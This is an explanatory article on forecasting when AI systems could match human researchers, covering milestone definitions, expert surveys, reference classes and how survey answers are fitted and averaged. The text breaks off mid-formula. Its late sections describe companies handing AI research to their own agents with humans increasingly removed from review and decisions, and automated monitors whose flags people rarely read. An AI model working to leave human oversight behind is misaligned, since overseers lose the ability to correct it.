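# Forecasting when AI could match human researchers: expert surveys, reference classes and analogies

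## What is being forecast, and what is a reference class?

Forecasts of human-level AI research estimate when AI systems could do the work of skilled human researchers. Most rest on expert opinion, which organisations collect through surveys and standing panels, or on comparison with earlier technologies, earlier research goals and sometimes imagined events such as an alien landing. Research gets more attention than other kinds of work because it includes AI research. A system that could do AI research could help build its successor. If it needed no human help, the result would be what Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls recursive self-improvement in *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic wrote in the same piece that "we are not there yet".

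### Six milestones

Human-level research ability has no single definition. People forecast dates for at least six milestones, and some of those dates are many decades apart, so a date means little unless the milestone is defined.

The least demanding of the six comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in which the company behind ChatGPT describes an "automated research intern". The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses an "automated coder" as a milestone in its model of AI progress. Three more definitions come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016; Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2023 round. The remaining one, a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), belongs to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and appears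 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Roughly from least to most demanding, they are:

| Milestone | Used by | What AI systems must be able to do | Physical work included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern | OpenAI | Do well-specified research jobs that people set and direct, some of them worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time | No |
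| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | Do all the programming at an AI company, in place of its human programmers | No |
| AI researcher | ESPAI | Do this whole occupation, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Hardly |
| AGI | LEAP | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | No |
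| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | ESPAI | Do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | ESPAI | Do any occupation, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |

The order is only approximate. "AI researcher" is probably the closest to what most people mean by human-level research ability, but it covers only one field, so a machine could meet it and still be useless in a biology laboratory. LEAP's AGI is much broader, since it covers lawyers and accountants as well as researchers. It also allows higher costs, so a system that did a researcher's job at four times the researcher's wage could count towards LEAP's AGI but would fail ESPAI's test.

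For LEAP, the Institute asked its panelists when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so their answers forecast the panel's opinion as well as what machines can do. A footnote to the same post describes AGI as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher bar than the main text's 90th percentile.

The order of HLMI and FAOL is even odder. In all three rounds that Grace and colleagues compare, the forecast date for FAOL was more than sixty years later than the date for HLMI. Yet an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too, which would make HLMI at least as hard as FAOL. FAOL is last in the table because of respondents' answers, not its wording.

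All three ESPAI milestones concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone puts them to work. The survey instructions read "Think feasibility, not adoption". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which is not the definition that respondents saw. They also conclude that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement about dates, but that much disagreement remains among people who share both a definition and the evidence.

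### Research automation in late 2026

By its own measurements, OpenAI had reached the research-intern level by September 2026. Its research staff were then using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, writing and running code as they go) for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Later that month, Anthropic published a different measure, which graded its research work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic found that Claude "leads" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means AL4, where the model does most of a task from a high-level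 prompt while a person supervises. Nothing had reached AL5. An Anthropic policy head was still citing the August figure in December, as Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports. Both companies were grading themselves from internal records that outsiders cannot inspect, and OpenAI calls its own measurements preliminary. The 26% figure also doesn't measure how close Anthropic is to an automated researcher, because the last tasks to be automated are likely to hold up everything else.

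In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported its findings from eleven weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, though much of that came from people using AI as an assistant. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

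Speeding up a laboratory is also different from automating a researcher, because a company could double its pace with tools that could not replace any of its staff. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for roughly this doubling of pace, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 10 filing in which the company declares the threshold met. Anthropic based that determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed in current ones, so even this claim about the present is partly a forecast.

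### Timelines, medians and quartiles

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the years in which AI systems could reach a milestone. F(t) is the probability that they reach it by the end of year t, so it never falls as t increases. The median year is when F(t) reaches 0.5, and the quartiles are the years when it reaches 0.25 and 0.75. F(t) need not reach 1, since a forecaster may think the milestone might never come. If it levels off below 0.5, the timeline has no median year.

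LEAP's spring 2026 figures make a convenient example. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Supposing that they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. The figure that people tend to repeat is 2050, but it holds only on the supposition. To remove the supposition, multiply each probability by 0.8:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
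- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%
- not before 2100: 20%

The unconditional median therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if the probability rises evenly across those years. (This treats the panel's medians as though one person had given them all, which is only approximately right.)

A median year is the year by which a forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival, not a predicted date of arrival. Someone who held exactly this timeline would see a 20% chance of arrival in 2039 or earlier and a 20% chance of no arrival before 2100, so neither outcome would prove them wrong.

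### The inside view and the outside view

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, uses a story from Kahneman's career to distinguish two ways of arriving at such probabilities. In the 1970s he was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to have a complete draft ready for the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

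Kahneman then asked a team member who was an expert in curriculum development to think of other teams that had tried to write a curriculum where none existed, and to recall how long they had needed from a comparable stage. The expert said that about 40% of those teams had never finished. The others, as far as he could recall, had all taken between seven and ten years. He also rated his own team as slightly below average in resources and potential. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

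The estimates on the slips of paper came from the inside view. Each member worked forward from the plan, the chapters already written and the difficulties anyone could foresee. The outside view ignores those details and starts from how similar projects turned out. Here it gave a 60% chance of finishing at all and, for the teams that did finish, a range of seven to ten years. (LEAP's question about AGI also has two parts, whether it will arrive and when.) The ranges from the two views did not overlap. The curriculum expert had known the record of similar projects all along, but he did not think to use it until somebody asked.

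This is only one story, though, and people retell it because the outside view proved more accurate. The expert was also working from memory rather than from a list. The story illustrates the distinction well, but we can't tell from it how often the outside view does better.

For AI research, an inside view might start from Anthropic's figures. The share of work led by Claude rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, and a straight line through the two measurements would reach 100% in early 2028. The forecast then depends on how hard the remaining work is, whether computing power runs short, and how far the company's grading can be trusted. Someone taking the outside view would set this trend aside at first and ask how often researchers have reached goals of this size when they expected to.

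### Reference classes and analogies

The other curriculum teams were a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to inform a forecast. To build one, a forecaster needs a rule for which cases belong and an outcome that can be checked for each case. The base rate is the share of cases with that outcome. In an invented example, a historian lists 50 research goals that leading scientists expected to reach within twenty years and finds that they reached 10 in time. The base rate is 10/50, or 20%.

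That number may be a poor guide. The historian's list may leave out forgotten goals, or AI research may have more money behind it than anything on the list. The choice of class also matters, because any project belongs to many classes. Kahneman's team was writing a curriculum, but it was also a group of academics with a government client, and a count of such groups might have given a different frequency. Still, a critic can point to where the count went wrong and propose a better one.

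An analogy compares one case with another and may have no frequency behind it. One person might compare human-level AI to powered flight, which prominent people dismissed shortly before it worked. Another might compare it to fusion power, which has stayed a few decades away for most of a century. Each has chosen a single case that resembles AI in the respect that suits their argument, and a single case doesn't show how often similar technologies succeed. They could build a reference class by collecting every technology that experts dismissed or promised and counting how each one turned out, but this would take much more work and might support neither view. Analogies can still be useful without a reference class, since the single case of flight is enough to show that confident experts can be wrong about what is possible.

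In one argument about AI, the speaker asks the listener to imagine aliens announcing that they will land in a few decades. The listener agrees that humanity would start preparing at once, and the speaker concludes that it should do the same for AI. As far as anyone knows, no aliens have ever landed. With zero cases out of zero, there is no base rate, so the comparison cannot make human-level AI research by 2050 any more or less probable. The speaker chose the arrival date, and the story can test only whether people who accepted such a date would think it reasonable to wait. A sceptic who replies that aliens never come, and that the worry about AI is therefore empty, also reads a frequency into a case that has none. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit by counting craters and tracking orbits, but that frequency doesn't help predict when a machine could do a researcher's job.

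## How does a survey turn opinions into a date?

Most of the dates in circulation come from surveys, because comparisons with other cases rarely supply one. The best known is 2047, the year by which the AI researchers who took part in ESPAI in October 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving. That date was calculated from their answers and need not match any one of them. AI Impacts chose whom to ask, each respondent gave three numbers, and the analysts fitted a curve to each set of three and averaged the curves. The date depends on all of these steps, including some statistical choices that the respondents never saw.

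### Choosing whom to ask

Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. This list, called a sampling frame, had about 21,800 names. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) replied.

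A fixed rule stops the organisers from picking experts whose opinions they like. But it selects people for publishing papers, which is a different skill from forecasting, and it misses researchers who don't publish. This gap seems to be growing. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the 2024 organisers think researchers at frontier companies (those building the most capable models) are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. Staff at these companies are also the first to see new systems. A higher response rate wouldn't help, because the missing researchers are never invited.

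The email described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people with strong views about risk would have no special reason to accept or refuse. It offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for an estimated 16 minutes of work. The team had first tested the payment by offering it to a random 5% of the list and not to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered it to everyone. They also sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders.

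Recipients could still find out more, because the email included some of the organisers' names and links to earlier rounds. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey, Grace (2025), who has led all four rounds, describes a 2022 trial of different logos. One belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Every combination of logos drew a response rate of 8 to 9% before reminders. Grace was also changing other parts of the email and admits that the trial was not a careful experiment, but a large effect would probably have shown up.

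### The people who did not reply

A 15% response rate is respectable for a survey of this size. Grace cites Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could be expected to get only about 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues, who surveyed AI researchers in a similar way, got 4%.

Even a survey with a respectable response rate can have a badly skewed sample, though. If 15% of the invited researchers respond and half of them hold some opinion, the share of all those invited who hold it could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. To narrow this range, we need to know something about those who didn't respond.

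Grace and colleagues compared public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These gaps distort the forecast only if the missing people would have given different dates. Highly cited respondents gave much the same HLMI dates as everyone else, so there is little sign of distortion from the citation gap. But respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. They made up about 39% of the respondents whose region the team knew, so including the missing ones would make the average date less than a year earlier, which is a tiny shift compared with the other uncertainties. This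 is a rough estimate, because it treats living in Asia and studying there as the same thing.

The possibility that people replied because of their views on AI is harder to rule out, but some facts count against it. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, and 95% of those who started reached the end, which means few people can have quit because the questions annoyed them. Grace adds that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample.

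That last check is a good answer to the charge that worried people inflated the risk figures. It is less useful for dates, because a test for worry would not detect a researcher who is excited by AI progress, expects it soon and enjoys being asked about it. There is also some evidence that people refused on principle. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't responded, and two of the twelve who used it wanted, among other motives, to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are far too few to support an estimate.

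The 2024 round had a lower response rate. Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, about 10%. The team analyzed 1,580 of those replies after removing the ones from people it had invited by mistake. The comparison with non-respondents dates from 2023 and may not apply to the 2024 round.

The survey seems to represent industry researchers least well. Frontier companies are gradually dropping out of the sampling frame, and in 2023 the industry researchers who were in it replied less often. If frontier researchers expect human-level AI sooner than academics do, ESPAI's dates are later than the field as a whole expects. Portfolio mentions that LEAP's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. This is some evidence of such a gap, but the heads of laboratories have products to sell and investors to persuade, and their staff may not share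 their optimism.

### Which questions each person sees

Respondents see only part of the survey because a computer assigns most of the questions at random. In 2023, half the sample received fixed-probabilities questions and entered the number of years until each milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half received fixed-years questions and entered the chance of reaching each milestone within certain numbers of years. The team had 1,714 usable forecasts for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

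The survey's sample sizes for individual questions are small because each person was randomly assigned only some of the questions, though a common misreading is that people skipped the rest. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The lowest response rate was 90%, for the fixed-probabilities question about when machines could take over the occupation of AI researcher. Random assignment also makes the groups comparable, since the people in them differ only by chance. If two large groups give very different dates, the difference is almost certainly due to the questions. Random assignment doesn't correct for bias in who replied to the survey, which affects all the groups equally.

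### Fitting a curve to three numbers

In the fixed-probabilities format, a respondent who answers the HLMI question with 5, 20 and 50 gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. These were the median answers to the three questions in 2023, so it is possible that no single respondent gave all three.

The analysts cleaned her answers first. If she had typed "2033" in a field meant for a number of years, they would have changed it to 10, and they would have changed "never" to 100,000,000 years. They deleted incomplete and non-numerical answers, along with those in which the probability fell over time, which is impossible. In total, they deleted just under 8% of the milestone answers.

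Next, the analysts turn her three points into a complete curve, F(t), giving a probability for every year. They need one because the other half of the sample answered in the opposite format, with probabilities for HLMI at 10, 20 and 40 years. There is no sensible way to average "20 years" with "30%". Once everybody has a curve, the analysts can read any year or any probability off it. (For FAOL the last interval was 50 years, not 40. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the team has kept it so that the rounds remain comparable.)

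Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters, a shape k and a scale θ:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here t is the number of years since the survey, and dividing by Γ(k) makes the total probability equal 1. Changing θ only stretches or shrinks the curve along the time axis. Doubling θ doubles the number of years until the cumulative probability reaches 10%, 50% or 90%, so the ratios between those times depend only on k.

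This is why the curve can't pass through three arbitrary points. Our respondent's 50% year is four times her 10% year (20 against 5). Only a gamma curve with k at about 1.52 has that ratio, and setting the 50% year to 20 then fixes θ, leaving no parameter to adjust. In a gamma curve of that shape, the 90% year is about 2.63 times the 50% year, so it falls at about 52.5 years rather than the 50 she gave.

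The miss is trivial for her. But suppose she had typed 100 as her last number, because she thinks some obstacle might be hard to overcome. The curve through her first two points would still reach 90% after about 52.5 years and pass 99% by year 100. It could come closer to her third answer only by moving away from the first two.

The analysts' software settles such conflicts by choosing the curve that minimises the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a later reanalysis of the same data, found that this method can fit the answers very poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave more than 99.9%, which raised the odds from 9 to 1 to nearly 7,000 to 1. The gap in probability is only about 0.1, so the curve with the smallest squared gaps was one that missed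 this point to match the other two. By Adamczewski's informal count, more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with what he calls flexible distributions, which pass through all three points exactly. He has published the fitted curves, but the mathematics behind them is proprietary. The switch barely changed the survey's overall result. He doesn't fully understand why, but it may be because most of the gamma fits were acceptable.

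### Averaging the curves

How the analysts combine the curves matters much more. For example, there are two obvious ways to average the curves of the respondent who typed 5, 20 and 50 and a sceptic who typed 50, 200 and 500.

One way to combine two people's forecasts is to pick a year and average their probabilities. If one person gives a 90% chance within 50 years and a sceptic gives 10%, the average is 50%, so the combined forecast reaches 50% after 50 years. Another way is to pick a probability and average the years. If the first person's forecast reaches 50% after 20 years and the sceptic's after 200, the combined forecast reaches 50% after 110 years. The same two opinions give dates 60 years apart, depending on the method.

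Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probabilities separately for each year. For n respondents, the aggregate forecast is (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)], which crosses 0.5 in 2047. Averaging years would not have worked with these data because some people typed "never". The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, against a median of 20, and the mean for a 90% chance was about 457,000 years. Four "nevers" among the 875 people who answered in that format would be enough to produce a mean that large. When the analysts average probabilities, a person who says "never" contributes a zero to each year of interest.

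That method has its own drawback, because it barely distinguishes a small probability from a tiny one. Adamczewski illustrates this with two pairs of forecasts and an alternative, the geometric mean of odds. This alternative converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n forecasts (the square root for two) and converts the result back into a probability. For 1% and 10%, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9, the square root of their product is about 1/30, and the resulting probability is 3.2%.

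| Two forecasts | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

In the second pair, one forecaster's probability is ten times lower, at 0.1%. This barely changes the ordinary average but cuts the geometric mean of odds by about two thirds. The geometric mean is better if she has good reasons for such a low number, because the ordinary average discards most of that information. If she is overconfident, the ordinary average is a sensible precaution because it limits her influence.

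ESPAI's analysts could not have used the geometric mean of odds directly. It multiplies the odds together, so a single answer of 0% makes the result zero. Many respondents typed 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves come so close to those values that a computer rounds them to 0% or 100%. Adamczewski tried capping the extreme answers first, and found that with caps at roughly 10% and 90% the geometric mean came out close to the ordinary average, which the published method uses. In effect, the published method treats every answer below 10% as if it were about 10%. He finds that extreme, since the survey had asked half of the respondents for the years by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance.

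The remaining option is the median. Suppose a third person in the example typed 10, 40 and 100 years. Her 50% is the median probability at 40 years, and her 40 years is the median answer for a probability of 50%. The median gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities or over years, and it would not move if the sceptic switched from 200 years to "never". But it ignores how far away the other answers are. If 51 people in a hundred say 0% and 49 say 100%, the median is 0%.

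In the survey's data, the median curve starts below the average and ends above it. In the early years, most people give HLMI almost no chance, but a minority give it a large one and pull the average up. In the late years, most people are nearly certain, but a few doubters hold the average down. Neither minority affects the median, so its curve rises more steeply and suggests more certainty about when HLMI will arrive.

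### Adamczewski's reanalysis

The two milestones themselves also raise a question of averaging. HLMI and FAOL are so alike in wording that Adamczewski treats them as two versions of one question. He pooled the answers, giving each version equal weight, and took the median of the flexible curves. His results for 2023 look quite different from the published ones:

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
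|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(For FAOL, Grace and colleagues give a 50% year of 2116, slightly later than in his table.)

The shift from 2047 to 2073 comes mainly from pooling the two milestones. When he keeps them separate and applies his own methods, the 50% years stay very close to the published ones. The median's effect is clearest at the 80% point. FAOL's 80% year is centuries later than HLMI's, so adding the FAOL answers should have moved the 80% year later than HLMI's 2110. The pooled year is 2103, so using the median must have more than offset the effect of pooling.

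Adamczewski reports high confidence in the flexible curves, which make almost no difference to the results, and moderate confidence in pooling. He has very low confidence in using the median, which has a large effect. He considers the average of probabilities reasonable too, and says he picked the median only because it gives the same answer in both directions.

He argues for pooling mostly because, when the HLMI and FAOL dates are reported separately, people can choose which to quote, and they usually choose the earlier one, HLMI. Among twenty papers citing the 2023 results, he found seven that quoted a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

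This is a fair complaint, but the pooled date of 2073 has a problem too. It is a compromise between two groups who answered different questions, and he chose to weight them equally. If the FAOL respondents understood their question differently, 2073 is not a date for either milestone. The published dates also merge answers that disagree, those to the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions. According to Portfolio, the 2024 round still reports HLMI and FAOL separately. So 2073 is better read as a measure of how much the headline date depends on the analyst than as a replacement for 2047.

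His advice on presentation is easier to accept. He suggests replacing the single 50% year with two points, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### A precise average of people who disagree

The change Adamczewski is most confident in concerns the shaded band around the curve and doesn't affect the dates. In the published charts, this band is a narrow 95% confidence interval for the average. The analysts draw it by bootstrapping. They pick respondents at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until they have a new sample of the same size. They average its curves, repeat this many times, and shade the region that holds the middle 95% of the averages. The band shows how much the average might have changed if different researchers from the same population had replied.

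The confidence interval around the average forecast doesn't measure how much the researchers agree. Suppose 500 researchers are certain that HLMI will exist by 2050 and another 500 are certain that it won't. The average probability is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 53%, even though none of the researchers holds that view. With 100,000 researchers split in the same way, the interval would shrink to a fraction of a percentage point, but they would disagree just as much.

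Something similar happened in ESPAI, where the number of usable HLMI forecasts rose from 461 in 2022 to 1,714 in 2023. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the larger sample alone would make the band about half as wide. Grace and colleagues warn in a note to their chart that the band is thinner because the sample is larger, and that the respondents' predictions had not converged.

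Adamczewski shades the middle half of the individual curves instead, because a band covering 95% of the experts would have filled almost the whole chart. On the pooled question, a quarter of the experts gave full automation by 2048 a chance of less than 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half ran from 25% to 100%. Opinion on FAOL alone is polarised, with one big cluster of answers near zero and another near certainty for 2080 and 2100.

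Some of this spread comes from the wording of the questions, because the pooled sample mixes people who saw different versions. But answers to a single version also vary widely. When the team asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 10% to 95%. The respondents don't seem to know how far apart their answers are. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and only 10% answered "a lot".

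## What do researchers and forecasters now expect?

Current forecasts run from 2027 to 2098. The latest date comes from ESPAI's 2024 round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 and Portfolio reported. The earliest come from the companies that build the most capable models, which expect AI systems to run their AI research without any people by 2027 or 2028, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Forecasts from LEAP's experts and superforecasters fall in between. In a small survey by Cybernews, a news publication, more than a fifth of respondents said they think AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

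| Forecast | When people answered | Who answered | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | HLMI | 50% by 2042 |
| ESPAI | December 2024 | The same survey | FAOL | 50% by 2098 |
| LEAP | April–May 2026 | Experts | AGI, once most panelists agree that it exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2050 |
| LEAP | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
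| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AGI, loosely defined | 22% say it exists; another 44% expect it within five years |
| Frontier companies | By November 2026 | The companies, according to Pistillo and colleagues | AI research with no human in the loop | 2027–2028 |

### ESPAI from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has kept most of its survey questions the same since 2016, so the rounds are fairly easy to compare. The sample sizes below come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' page on the 2024 results.

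| Round | Respondents | HLMI: 50% chance by | Years away | FAOL: 50% chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round. Grace and colleagues describe 2047 as 13 years earlier than the 2022 date, which makes it 2060.)

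The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months before October 2023. The release of ChatGPT during that period may explain part of the shift, but AI Impacts had also widened the survey from two publication venues to six, so some of the change could come from asking different people. The 2024 round used the same six venues as 2023, and the date moved another five years earlier. That shift is smaller, but it is better evidence that opinion was changing.

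Over eight years, researchers' expected wait for HLMI shortened from 45 years to 18. If they had stuck to 2061, it would have shortened only to 37.

The FAOL date has moved much more, first 28 years later, then 48 years earlier, then another 18 years earlier. These shifts are so large partly because the average curve is so flat. In Adamczewski's figures for the published 2023 method, the chance of FAOL rises from 20% in 2051 to 50% in 2110, or about half a percentage point a year. The chance of HLMI rises from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, or almost two points a year. If every respondent had been slightly more optimistic and added five points to each probability, the HLMI date would have moved about three years earlier and the FAOL date about ten. So a change of a decade or two in the FAOL date could reflect a fairly small change of opinion.

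A 50% date also doesn't show how likely a milestone is to arrive much earlier. In 2023, the average forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. Someone worried about being caught unprepared might reasonably care more about those years than about the 50% dates of 2047 and 2116.

AI Impacts published the 2024 answers 21 months after collecting them. The respondents answered more than a year before February 2026, when Anthropic still rated less than 1% of its research work as led by Claude. The forecast dates in the series have been moving earlier, and the respondents have seen a lot since, but it's hard to know what they would say now because nobody has published a newer round.

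### The LEAP panel and the Cybernews survey

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round, so it can't easily tell whether individual researchers have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute can, because its LEAP project surveys the same panel every month, usually on a different subject, such as robotics, the economy or AI research. The panel includes leading AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Members of the public also take part, so the Institute can compare their forecasts with those of the experts and superforecasters.

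Nine months of AI progress raised forecasts of AI's effect on society, but only slightly. In the wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale of technological importance, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

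The AGI question was new in this wave. The superforecasters and the experts both gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Superforecasters have a reputation for caution about AI, but here they were no more cautious than the experts.

The experts' answers to the two questions are a little hard to reconcile. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI will reach at least level 9, the same level as agriculture, by 2040. But their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Perhaps they think AI could matter that much without beating 90th-percentile professionals at nearly everything. Or a minority with very high estimates may have raised the 35%, which is a mean, while the AGI figures are medians.

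The Institute also asked about a milestone that is much easier to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Panelists forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

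When the survey opened, the best score was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double about every four months. At that pace from 8 May, the best score would pass eight hours before the end of 2026, because eight hours is only about 1.4 doublings above the Mythos score. Experts who predicted eight hours for 2030 must therefore have expected the trend to slow a great deal, unless they hadn't seen the Mythos result.

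The typical expert also seems to expect a gap of about twenty years between AI that can reliably do day-long software tasks and AGI. This gap accounts for much of the difference between LEAP's forecasts and those of people with shorter timelines, many of whom think that once AI can do the software work, it will soon be able to do the rest of AI research.

Respondents to the Cybernews survey expected AGI much sooner. The survey ran online from 1 to 9 October 2026, and all 103 participants had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. Playtech reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. The median answer would therefore be three to five years, or by about 2031.

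Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 respondents at random from all AI researchers, the 22.3% could be off by about eight percentage points in either direction through chance alone, so the true share could plausibly be 15% or 30%. But sampling error is too small to explain the gap between these answers and LEAP's. Either the two surveys reached different kinds of researchers, or their respondents were answering different questions.

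Just over half of the respondents (52.4%) said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% thought current methods were enough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, would need one. But 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since 52.4% and 66% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of respondents must have held both views about AGI. The two views are consistent, because a breakthrough could come within five years, but it is strange to predict when one will.

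### Inside and outside the companies

Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI agents. They use "handoff" for the process by which companies delegate AI research to their own AI agents, and they count it as complete when no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of it. It has three parts:

- **Carrying out the work.** This is the most advanced. Anthropic estimates that in more than 90% of its research work AI does at least large chunks under close human direction. OpenAI's research staff were using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November 2026, up from 3.1 in September.
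- **Reviewing the work.** Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.
- **Making decisions.** People still set the overall direction and decide whether to start a costly training run or release a model.

Their case for a quick finish is mostly about incentives. It uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a company speeds up a share p of its work by a factor s, the whole process goes faster by a factor of

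1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

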